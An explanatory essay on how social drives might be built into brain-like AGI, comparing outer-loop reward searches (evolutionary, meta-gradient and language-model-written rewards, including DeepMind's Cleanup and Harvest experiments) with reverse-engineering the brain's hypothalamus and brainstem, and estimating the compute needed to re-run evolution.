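# Two routes to social drives for brain-like AGI: outer-loop search and reverse-engineering the brain

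## Innate drives and the two ways to obtain them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI would have a learning algorithm that works on the same principles as the human brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asks how people could use such a machine safely in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he has continued to revise. He says its source code will have a slot for a reward function, which scores what happens to the machine and so determines what it learns to want. Programmers can put any code they like in the slot. Byrnes expects that the wrong code would make the machine callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says no one yet knows what the right code is.

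One proposal is to give AGI social drives like those of people. Most humans feel for others who suffer and care what others think of them, and at least part of this seems to be inborn. An AGI with similar drives might treat people decently for similar reasons. Its builders would first need those drives in a form that a computer can run. They could search for them automatically, with something like simulated evolution, or work out how the human brain produces them and write the equivalent in code.

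### Reward, drives and lifetimes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. After the agent takes an action, the reward function takes the result as input and returns a number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever led to high numbers becomes more likely. For an agent learning to play Pac-Man, the reward function could be a few lines of code that return 10 when the agent eats a pellet and −500 when a ghost catches it. The agent moves at random at first, but after many thousands of games it clears the maze and avoids ghosts, although nobody wrote rules for doing either.

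The same learning algorithm can learn chess from one reward function and Go from another, but it learns nothing from an empty one. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes writes that if the reward function of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would output random moves forever and would certainly not start fighting for justice. He thinks that the human brain runs a variant of *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which the agent also builds a model of its world and uses it to predict how a plan will turn out. AI researchers have not yet invented the exact variant.

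The brain's reward function has many components. An innate drive is a component that the genome specifies, such as hunger. Social instincts are the innate drives and reactions from which compassion, guilt, pride, jealousy and similar feelings develop. Drives differ from goals. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt; that goal develops from a person's drives and what they have learned about money and lenders. Drives also differ from whatever natural selection favours. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, points out that a reward for leaving descendants would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals instead have more immediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration.

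All this learning takes place within a lifetime, which here means one complete run of a learning agent from its untrained state.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would not get social instincts just by being intelligent. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can master language, mathematics and elaborate planning, and can answer questions about honour correctly, but are not moved by the answers. This evidence is informal and partly based on people he knows, and he grants that sociopaths do have some social instincts. If he is right, developers will have little commercial reason to build them in, because an agent without compassion could pass every test of ability. By contrast, he expects developers who leave out curiosity to find out quickly, because their agent would not learn much.

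### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

To copy a drive from the brain, one has to know where in the brain it is located. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, according to whether a region does anything useful before it has learned. The Learning Subsystem is chiefly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, the second post of his series, he proposes that the signals from these regions at first help the animal no more often than chance, and improve only through learning. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and active from birth, and it supplies the rewards from which the Learning Subsystem learns.

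This view differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate because the genome still specifies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. An animal can even learn an innate behaviour from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can detect whether a song sounds right but does not specify how to sing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up singing much the same song.

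Byrnes places drives in the Steering Subsystem because the genome cannot specify connections from neurons whose roles are set by learning. Mice, for example, run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird. A mouse's visual cortex may well come to store that pattern, but which neurons store it depends on what the mouse has seen and how its learning went. The genome is fixed before any of that happens, so no gene can specify a connection from those neurons to the ones for running away. The reaction needs a detector that the genome can build without learning, and mice have one in the brainstem, connected directly to an escape circuit. Byrnes thinks this is also why mammals have two visual systems. The visual cortex serves the learning part of the brain, and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, serves the hardwired part.

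The difficulty is greater for social drives. Looking foolish in front of a colleague one admires is painful, but no hardwired circuit contains the concept of a colleague. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how such a circuit can respond to a concept that the brain learned but never labelled. Reverse-engineering social instincts requires solving this problem.

The argument about the genome assumes that the cortex has no built-in concepts. If it did have them, the genome could connect innate drives to them. Many scientists believe that it does. Byrnes lists among his opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex resembles a neural network that is already partly trained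 at the start. Byrnes counts on his own side the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and, with some reservations, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. He finds it hard to tell how mainstream his hypothesis is, because few neuroscientists have posed the question in his terms.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that AI relies mainly on learning while animals rely on innate structure. Spiders spin webs and whales swim soon after birth, yet the laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* explains that the genome can hold only a small fraction of the information in a brain's wiring. Zador proposes a "genomic bottleneck," in which the genome stores the wiring diagram in compressed form. Byrnes instead sees the same limit as a reason to expect learning. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming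 signals in many combinations, and he finds it hard to believe that a genome of under a gigabyte specifies each connection. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives these cells' output has to learn how to use it.

Web-spinning does not settle the matter, since a hardwired region could produce it while the rest of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes criticizes Zador for not distinguishing between brain regions, but his own case is not conclusive either. Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether a baby who sticks out her tongue is imitating an adult or reacting to anything interesting. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is consistent with evolution having put its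 special-purpose circuitry there, though it does not rule out some in the cortex as well. Byrnes says that his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has managed to explain while assuming the hypothesis, which is hard for anyone else to check. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

If Byrnes is right, someone who wants to copy human social drives can concentrate on less than a tenth of the brain. If Pinker is right, even a perfect description of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave out part of what makes people sociable, because that part is in the cortex.

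### Inner and outer loops

If the Pac-Man agent's programmer cannot decide whether a collision with a ghost should deduct 50, 500 or 5,000 points, she could write a program that trains a new agent from scratch with each value and counts how many mazes each one clears after training. Each training run is one pass through the inner loop and corresponds to a lifetime. The outer loop is the code that launches the runs, compares the results and picks the next values to try. An outer-loop search is any automated process that runs many lifetimes with different designs and keeps or adjusts those that score best.

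This example has two scores. The agent learns from its reward, which counts pellets and ghosts. The search ranks designs by a fitness function, here the number of mazes cleared, which no agent ever receives. Natural selection is an outer loop in the same sense. It favours genomes that leave more copies of themselves, while the animals carrying them learn from hunger, pain and affection.

There is more than one way to compare this process with the making of an AI. In the version that was common in AI safety around 2019, the training run itself plays the part of evolution. People set an automated search going, and it finds an intelligent algorithm whose workings they do not understand, much as natural selection found the human brain. Byrnes argued against this picture in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) and offered another, which he now calls "genome =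 ML code" (ML for machine learning):

| In humans | In a brain-like AGI |
| --- | --- |
| Genome | Source code, including the learning algorithm and the reward function |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training run |
| Adult | Trained model |
| Natural selection | Engineers who write the source code |

Most of the disagreement is about the last row. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm and the reward function themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning today. In his view, outer-loop search could play a smaller role by setting numbers that nobody knows how to choose in advance, such as the relative strengths of different drives.

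The analogy is loose in places. An adult goes on learning, and Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like AGI, so "trained model" means a snapshot of something that will keep changing. The genome also differs from ordinary source code. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), a geneticist and a computer scientist, argue that neither "blueprint" nor "program" captures the indirect way in which a genome gives rise to an organism. They compare it instead to a generative model, a compressed representation from which a neural network can produce new examples of a kind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) likewise rejects both the blueprint and the algorithm as descriptions. The division of labour in the table survives both objections, because some things still have to be in place before learning starts, and in an AGI somebody or something has to supply them. But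 biologists can't expect to read the reward function line by line from the genome, so whoever wants to copy it will have to study the circuits that the genome helps to build.

### Social-instinct AGI and the two routes

Byrnes calls a machine a "social-instinct AGI" if its reward function contains drives modelled on those behind human social and moral feeling. He contrasts it with "controlled AGI", whose designers try to make the machine pursue exactly the aim they have in mind, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. The designers of a social-instinct AGI do not know in detail what goals it will end up with. They base their confidence on the drives they installed and on their understanding of how such drives combine with experience to produce motives.

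Designers need not copy every human drive. Byrnes would like to weaken jealousy and strengthen compassion, and he guesses that the two depend on separate circuits. But he notes that a sense of fairness may develop from the same reactions as jealousy, so an AGI without jealousy might not care about equality at all.

An AGI with human social drives may not behave well, even though people with these drives often do, because it will not resemble a human in every respect. It may have far more virtual neurons than a skull could hold, and it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers therefore need to understand how the drives produce the behaviour. Upbringing alone is not enough either. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and the animals did not acquire human values.

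The first route to such drives is an outer-loop search. Programmers build a simulated world in which agents have to live with one another, run many lifetimes in it with different reward functions, and keep the reward functions whose agents behave best by some measure of cooperation or kindness. The search can range from adjusting a few numbers in a reward function that people wrote to designing the entire agent, including its learning algorithm. This route appeals to people because nobody has to understand compassion to find it, just as natural selection produced compassion without anyone understanding it.

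The second route is reverse-engineering, which means understanding what a brain circuit computes well enough to write equivalent code. Neuroscientists would identify the cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem that underlie social drives, establish which signals go in and which rewards and reactions come out, and describe the calculation between them. Programmers would then write that calculation into the reward function, without having to copy the circuit neuron by neuron. Researchers have already found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociality, and others that control aggression. Byrnes expects the same to hold in humans.

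Both routes rest on the assumption that AGI will be brain-like, which is disputed. The leading AI systems are large language models, which developers train first to predict human-written text and then with reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks that these models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation and that the models will not grow into AGI. In 2026 he gave the example that no language model of the day could found a company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Many AI researchers think that large enough language models will suffice, and the Asterisk essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later than that.

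Some of the problem would remain even if he were wrong about the brain. He argues that the reward function is an especially important choice in any AGI that works as a reinforcement-learning agent, whether or not its learning algorithm resembles the cortex. But there would be much less reason to expect the drives that make people kind to make the machine kind too, because those drives evolved to steer a human brain.

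## How an outer-loop search finds a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), gave a precise definition of the reward function that an outer-loop search is looking for. Two of them are computer scientists and the third, Richard Lewis, is a psychologist, and they wanted to explain the rewards of animals as well as those of machines. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), wrote the definition as a formula:

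$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \{ F(h) \}$$

The symbols, from right to left, have these meanings:

- $h$ is a history, the complete record of what an agent observed and did in its lifetime.
- $F$ is the fitness function. It takes a history and returns one number, such as the amount of food the agent ate.
- $\langle A(r), E \rangle$ stands for agent $A$ living in environment $E$ and learning from reward function $r$. Chance plays a part, so the same agent can have different histories in the same environment, and the second $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them.
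- $P$ is a distribution over environments. The first $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the environments that the agent might find itself in.
- $R_A$ is the set of reward functions that the search can choose from, and arg max picks the one with the highest average fitness.

In the Pac-Man example, $R_A$ contains three reward functions, one for each possible ghost penalty, and $F$ counts the mazes that an agent clears after training. $A$ covers everything about the learner, including its learning algorithm and its settings. The result, $r^*_A$, has the subscript $A$ because a reward function that suits one learner may not suit another.

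### Why the best reward is not fitness itself

The obvious candidate for $r$ is fitness. If fitness is the amount of food eaten, the agent could get a point for each meal. Singh and his colleagues require $R_A$ to include this fitness-based reward, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, and in their experiments it did much better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a tiny grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in its life, on average over 200 runs. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function in the search gave a weight of 0.147 to eating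 and 0.989 to taking an action that the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. With that reward, the bird ate about 409 worms.

The bird with the fitness-based reward failed because it plans with a model based only on its present observation. The model keeps predicting food where the bird once found some, so the bird gets stuck. A reward for novelty doesn't repair the model, but it keeps the bird moving between corridors. Singh and colleagues think a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the learner's limits. An agent could do without them if it had a long enough life, a stable world and a learning algorithm that eventually finds the best behaviour. The researchers cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature with a perfect understanding of cause and effect would do best by caring only about its number of descendants. Real creatures lack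 that understanding, so they do better if they care about food and sex.

A second experiment produced something like a new drive. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The best penalty for thirst was 0.04. If being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

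The winning function also shows how easily one could misread the output of a search. It gives a reward of 1.0 to an agent that is fed and thirsty but only 0.5 to one that is fed and not thirsty, so a reader could conclude that thirst is pleasant after a meal. But the 1.0 hardly affects fitness, and almost any number would have done, because an agent is rarely fed and thirsty at once. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it stays fed for a single step.

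In a third experiment, food appeared only inside boxes, and only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less next to a half-open box (−0.01) than elsewhere (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes before there was any food, so they had already learned to open them when the food arrived. The boxes were in different places in each environment, so each agent had to learn how to reach them. The reward function encoded only that opening boxes is worthwhile, which was true in every environment.

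In these experiments, the researchers could try a large share of the possible reward functions one by one. This soon becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. With five candidate values for each situation, seven situations give 78,125 reward functions, and fourteen give more than six billion. Larger searches need a way to choose which reward functions to try next, and researchers have used evolution, calculus and programs that write programs.

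### Evolution over a population

An evolutionary search starts with a population of agents whose reward functions differ in a few numbers. Each agent lives and learns from its own rewards. The program then measures each agent's fitness, removes agents that did badly, and replaces them with copies of agents that did well, randomly changing some of the numbers in the copies' reward functions. It repeats this many times. The programmers have to supply a simulated world, a fitness function, and a form for the reward function with adjustable numbers in it. The search returns the reward functions that survive. Because it uses only the final fitness scores, the method works even if nobody can describe mathematically how the reward affects fitness.

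The idea goes back to *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), in which Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their simulated organisms inherited two neural networks. One chose the organism's actions. The other evaluated its situation, and these evaluations trained the first network during the organism's life. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations the second network should evaluate as good or bad. Organisms with useful evaluating networks survived and passed those networks on. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

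In *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this simulation as open-source code and ran 4,000 trials. They also replaced the neural networks that choose actions with short lists of if-then rules that the agent can adjust as it learns. Agents that used rules and learned but did not evolve survived about 74 steps longer, on average, than agents that used neural networks and both learned and evolved. So changing how the agent represents its behaviour helped more than adding evolution to learning.

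Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind applied the method on a far larger scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes thousands of actions in a game, and the result gives it almost no information about which of them helped, so agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing.

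The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward with a separate weight for each of 13 game events, such as picking up the enemy flag or tagging an opponent. In the inner loop, an agent learned to maximize the weighted sum of these events. In the outer loop, evolution adjusted the weights, using the probability that the agent's team would win as the fitness function. Early in training, the agents had a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

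These agents became much better than agents whose rewards the researchers had tuned by hand. Pairs of them captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players. Two professional game testers practised against one pair for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of the games. Some of the advantage came from faster reactions, since the agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and the humans in 559. The agents also tagged more accurately, but they still beat humans after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

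The experiment shows that evolution can tune rewards for a complicated game with teammates, but it provides little evidence about kindness. Teammates win and lose together, so helping one never requires a sacrifice. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate around, but later they mostly stopped, presumably because other tactics won more games.

When a strong agent replaced a weak one, the copy kept the strong agent's trained network as well as its reward weights, as if children were born with everything their parents had learned. This saves a lot of training, but it also means that no reward function has to guide an agent all the way from its untrained state. Because the weights kept changing as the agents improved, the search produced a schedule of rewards for one long training run. Before putting such rewards into a new machine, someone would have to check that they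 work from the start of training.

Jaderberg and colleagues also note that the population tends to lose its diversity and that selection is greedy, favouring what helps now over what would help later. Evolution is also slow when there are many numbers to set, because each lifetime yields a single score and most random changes are useless. The search is more complicated still when the agents are one another's environment. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents live on a single timeline, cannot go back to improve on past choices, and evolve alongside others whose behaviour is changing too. Under these conditions, which also hold for natural selection, a reward that once helped an agent survive may stop helping.

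### Differentiating through a lifetime

Calculus makes it faster to adjust many numbers at once. If the learning algorithm is a smooth mathematical function, a program can calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned, and therefore the agent's fitness. This quantity is called a meta-gradient. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used meta-gradients to train a neural network as the reward function. The network takes everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime so far as input and outputs a number.

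The agent starts each lifetime untrained, with its behaviour determined by parameters θ. It acts, receives rewards from the reward network, and adjusts θ to get more of them. The reward network has parameters η, and after every few of the agent's adjustments the program changes η in the direction

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E} \left\{ G^{\text{life}} \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \; \nabla_\eta \theta \right\}$$

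Here $J$ is the expected fitness, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $G^{\text{life}}$ is the agent's total task score over the rest of its lifetime, which serves as fitness. The middle factor is the change in $\theta$ that would have made the action more likely, and the last factor is the effect of the reward parameters on $\theta$. Suppose an action led to a high score, and a slightly larger reward for entering a new room would have made the agent more likely to take that action. The product is then positive for that reward, so the program increases the reward.

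Calculating the effects of each reward exactly would mean following them through thousands of adjustments to the agent, which is infeasible. Zheng and colleagues follow them through a limited number of adjustments and use a second network to estimate how the rest of the agent's lifetime will go.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. Standard hand-designed curiosity rewards kept it exploring after there was nothing left to find. In another world, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the task's own score never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible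 strategy. In a third, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. The learned reward turned negative a few attempts before each swap, which made the agent less committed to the object it currently favoured and quicker to switch.

The researchers also gave the finished reward to learners that played no part in the search. It still helped when they swapped left with right and up with down, and it helped agents with a different learning algorithm. This matters for brain-like AGI because, until someone writes the brain's learning algorithm in code, any search has to use some other learner and hope that the result carries over. Success in one small grid with two standard algorithms is encouraging, but the bird experiment gives a reason for doubt. The novelty reward in that experiment was so valuable because it made up for a particular flaw in the bird's planning, and a learner without that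 flaw might not need it.

Meta-gradients require a differentiable learning algorithm and a range of scored tasks. The short window also makes it hard to credit a reward for effects that appear late in an agent's life, and the second network only estimates those effects. The search produces a large table of network weights. Zheng and colleagues, whose worlds each contained only one agent, learned what their rewards did by watching the agents behave, which is much easier in a grid world than it would be in a society.

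### Searching over reward programs

A reward function can also be a short program, which people can read once the search finds it. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) describes an early search of this kind. Genetic programming assembles programs from small pieces, tests them, and recombines parts of those that score best. In the paper's experiments, agents learned better with some of the resulting reward functions than with the natural reward for the task. The weakness of this method is that most random edits to a program break it or make it worse.

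An outer-loop search can use a language model instead of random mutation to edit reward functions. *Eureka* (2023) gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a description of a task for a simulated robot and the code for the simulation. GPT-4 writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a robot with each one and measures how well the robot does the task. GPT-4 then gets a summary of the training results, including how the separate parts of the reward behaved, and writes improved versions of the best candidate.

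Eureka's reward functions performed as well as or better than those written by human experts on every task in one set of simulations and on 15 of 20 in a set that required dexterous hands. They also beat the rewards of an earlier system in which the language model worked largely from ready-made components. Scores fell when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, but on most tasks in the first set they still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

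Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and some successful ones correlated negatively. This is good for controlling a robot hand, because the search found solutions that the experts had missed, but it is less encouraging for someone who hopes to recover a human drive. Even though the search used a language model trained on human writing and its rewards competed with human-written ones, it tended to find different rewards that worked.

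Program search also needs a score to rank the candidates. For a robot, the score is simple, such as whether the hand has turned the object the right way up. A search for compassion would need a measure of how compassionately an agent behaved, and a readable program would not make up for a bad measure.

### Evolving altruism in Cleanup and Harvest

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) came closest to searching for a social drive. It used two games in which actions that benefit each player in the short run harm everyone later. Five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn one point for each apple they collect.

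In Cleanup, apples in a field grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and eventually they stop growing. Cleaning the water earns nothing and takes time away from collecting apples. Each player would rather someone else did it, but if nobody cleans, there are no apples for anyone. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. A player who picks everything in sight does well briefly, but then the whole group runs short. Players can also fine one another, which takes one point from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the player who receives it.

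Each agent learned from its own points plus an extra reward that depended on how all five players were doing. The simulation kept a running total for every player, which faded over time:

$$e_t = 0.975 \, e_{t-1} + r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of points the player has just received. An apple adds one to the total at first and about half as much 27 steps later. A small neural network took the five totals, with the agent's own always in first place, and calculated the extra reward:

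$$u = v^{\top} \sigma ( W^{\top} f + b )$$

The vector $f$ contains the five totals, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W$, $b$ and $v$ are the weights that evolution sets. The network has only two units between input and output, so the whole genome of the social drive is fourteen weights. Depending on their values, an agent could enjoy other players' success, resent it or ignore it.

The population had 50 agents, and 500 games ran in parallel. The agents learned within a game by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, evolution copied the more successful agents and changed some of their weights by up to 0.1. An agent's fitness was a slow-moving average of its points from apples, minus any fines. The extra reward did not count towards fitness.

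Wang and colleagues varied how players were grouped and whether they shared a reward network. They either drew the five players in each game at random or grouped players who had recently been about equally cooperative. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how much a player had cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its score fell below the group's average. Each agent either had its own reward network or shared one with the other four players in its game. The shared networks evolved as a separate population, and a network's fitness was the total score of the group that used it. Each agent's behaviour still evolved according to that agent's own score.

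| Reward network | Who played together | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random players | Group score near 0 | Group score near 400 |
| None | Equally cooperative players | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random players | No better | Slightly better |
| One per agent | Equally cooperative players | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by the group | Random players | Very high | Very high |

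Whether the same fourteen weights evolved into a useful reward function therefore depended on which agents played together. With random partners and separate networks, evolution favoured selfish rewards, because a generous agent cleaned the water while the others ate. Grouping cooperative players together prevented this, but only for agents that also had a reward network to evolve. Sharing a reward network prevented it without any sorting. That is useful because sorting requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, which is usually unavailable outside a simulation.

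The researchers tried a second version in which the inputs were the points each player expected to receive soon. It did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents had to learn to make good predictions before the extra reward could help them. In Harvest, it also led to more fines and a less equal distribution of apples than the version that used running totals of past points, where the players shared the apples very evenly.

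The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had strong effects in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that these agents needed a more complicated reward to keep anyone from taking too many apples. They see this as a reason to evolve the reward rather than design it by hand, since nobody could have predicted the right balance for each game. Because the weights differed between games, neither result is a general drive to cooperate.

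Two features of the experiment made the search much easier than a search for human social instincts would be. First, the fitness of the shared networks was the welfare of the group. The researchers had already decided that agents should serve the group, and evolution only had to find a reward that would get selfish learners to do it. Second, every agent was given the exact number of points the others had received. A human brain has to infer another person's pleasure from a face or a voice, which raises the symbol grounding problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed perfect knowledge of others' rewards, and propose replacing it with something like a smile or a frown, which could be noisy or even deceptive.

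Their comparison with an earlier experiment shows that good behaviour reveals little about the drive behind it. Hughes and colleagues had given agents a reward from behavioural economics that subtracts points for having more or less than the others, roughly like guilt and envy in people. The evolved reward for Cleanup was closer to simple pleasure in other players' success, and it did about as well as the hand-designed one. A search that ranks agents by how many apples the group collects would therefore score the two about equally. If the human drive differs from both, such a search could easily succeed without finding it.

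## What the search would cost in compute

Wang and colleagues could run 500 games in parallel because their agents were small and each game lasted only 1,000 steps. A search for drives that suit a brain-like AGI would need much larger learners with much longer lives. The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. An outer-loop search costs roughly

$$C = G \times N \times C_{\text{life}} + C_{\text{world}}$$

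Here $G$ is the number of generations and $N$ is the number of agents in each. $C_{\text{life}}$ is the compute needed to run one agent from its untrained state to the end of its life. $C_{\text{world}}$ is the compute needed to simulate everything the agents perceive and act on.

Judging a reward function usually takes more than the one life allowed for in the formula, because a good design can do badly by chance. Singh and colleagues therefore averaged their bird's results over 200 runs. Averaging over $n$ lives reduces the effect of chance only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a search needs four times as many lives to detect a difference half as large. Social drives add to the compute because an agent needs companions. If all the companions are candidates too, each life still produces a score, but if they are a fixed set of equally large learners, running them uses compute without testing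 any new designs.

### Calendar time

A program can simulate all the lifetimes of one generation at once on separate computers, but not all the generations, because each one consists of modified copies of the previous one's survivors, which aren't known until those agents have lived. Some searches let generations overlap, but a line of 1,000 ancestors still takes 1,000 lifetimes, one after another. If each lifetime takes an hour to simulate, the search lasts about six weeks. If each takes a week, it lasts about 19 years, and if each takes a month, about 83 years.

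Nobody knows how fast a brain-like agent could run. At ten times human speed, a 30-year upbringing would take three years, and 1,000 generations would take 3,000 years. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (Byrnes, 2021) considers whether copies of one agent could learn in parallel. Suppose ten copies of a mind like an eight-year-old's each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show or building a sandcastle. If a programmer could merge everything they learned into one mind, that mind would gain ten hours of childhood experience in one hour.

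A commenter on the post points out that AI systems already learn this way. DeepMind's AlphaZero became good at board games within hours by playing huge numbers of games in parallel. Byrnes agrees that parallel learning would help, but he doesn't know whether it would cut 30 years of experience to 15 or to two, since some lessons have to come before others. Social learning may be especially hard to divide up, because people learn whom to trust from a long history with particular individuals. Ten copies that each spend an hour with a stranger don't have that history.

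### Estimates for re-running evolution

Evolving the whole brain, including its learning algorithm, as natural selection did, would take the most compute of any search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to do this in a year. They started with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time, and gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. They then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Humans add almost nothing to this total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

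To fit a billion years into one, the computer must run these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The most detailed models that Shulman and Bostrom consider take about 10¹⁰, and models that treat many neurons as a unit might take as little as one per neuron. They give the required speed as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, but multiplying their inputs gives 10³⁴ at the low end. Running for a year at the corrected range of speeds would take between 3×10⁴¹ and 3×10⁵¹ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and they calculated that a century of continued hardware progress would not close the gap.

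The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when people could afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She compared the training of such an AI with several biological processes, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her evolution anchor treats natural selection as one enormous search and counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list her inputs:

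$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP per second each} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% weight in her forecast, and people generally use it as a loose upper limit. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with predicting the AI boom but says her headline forecast of AGI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The 10⁴¹ figure is an estimate of what happened in the past and was only a small part of that forecast, so doubts about the forecast don't count against it.

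Both estimates leave out the compute needed to simulate the environment, including whatever the animals see, eat and run from. Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to estimate this. Nuño Sempere's figures run from 5×10²⁷ FLOP to at least 4×10²⁹, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Ege Erdil calculated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could power at the physical limit of efficiency, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. A blogger estimated that simulating the whole planet molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

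These figures differ so much because they are estimates for different worlds. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They noticed that any answer would be speculation about what evolution could have worked with, while the estimate was meant to be based on what evolution did. They redid Erdil's calculation using the human body's efficiency instead of the physical limit and got an upper bound of 2×10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure.

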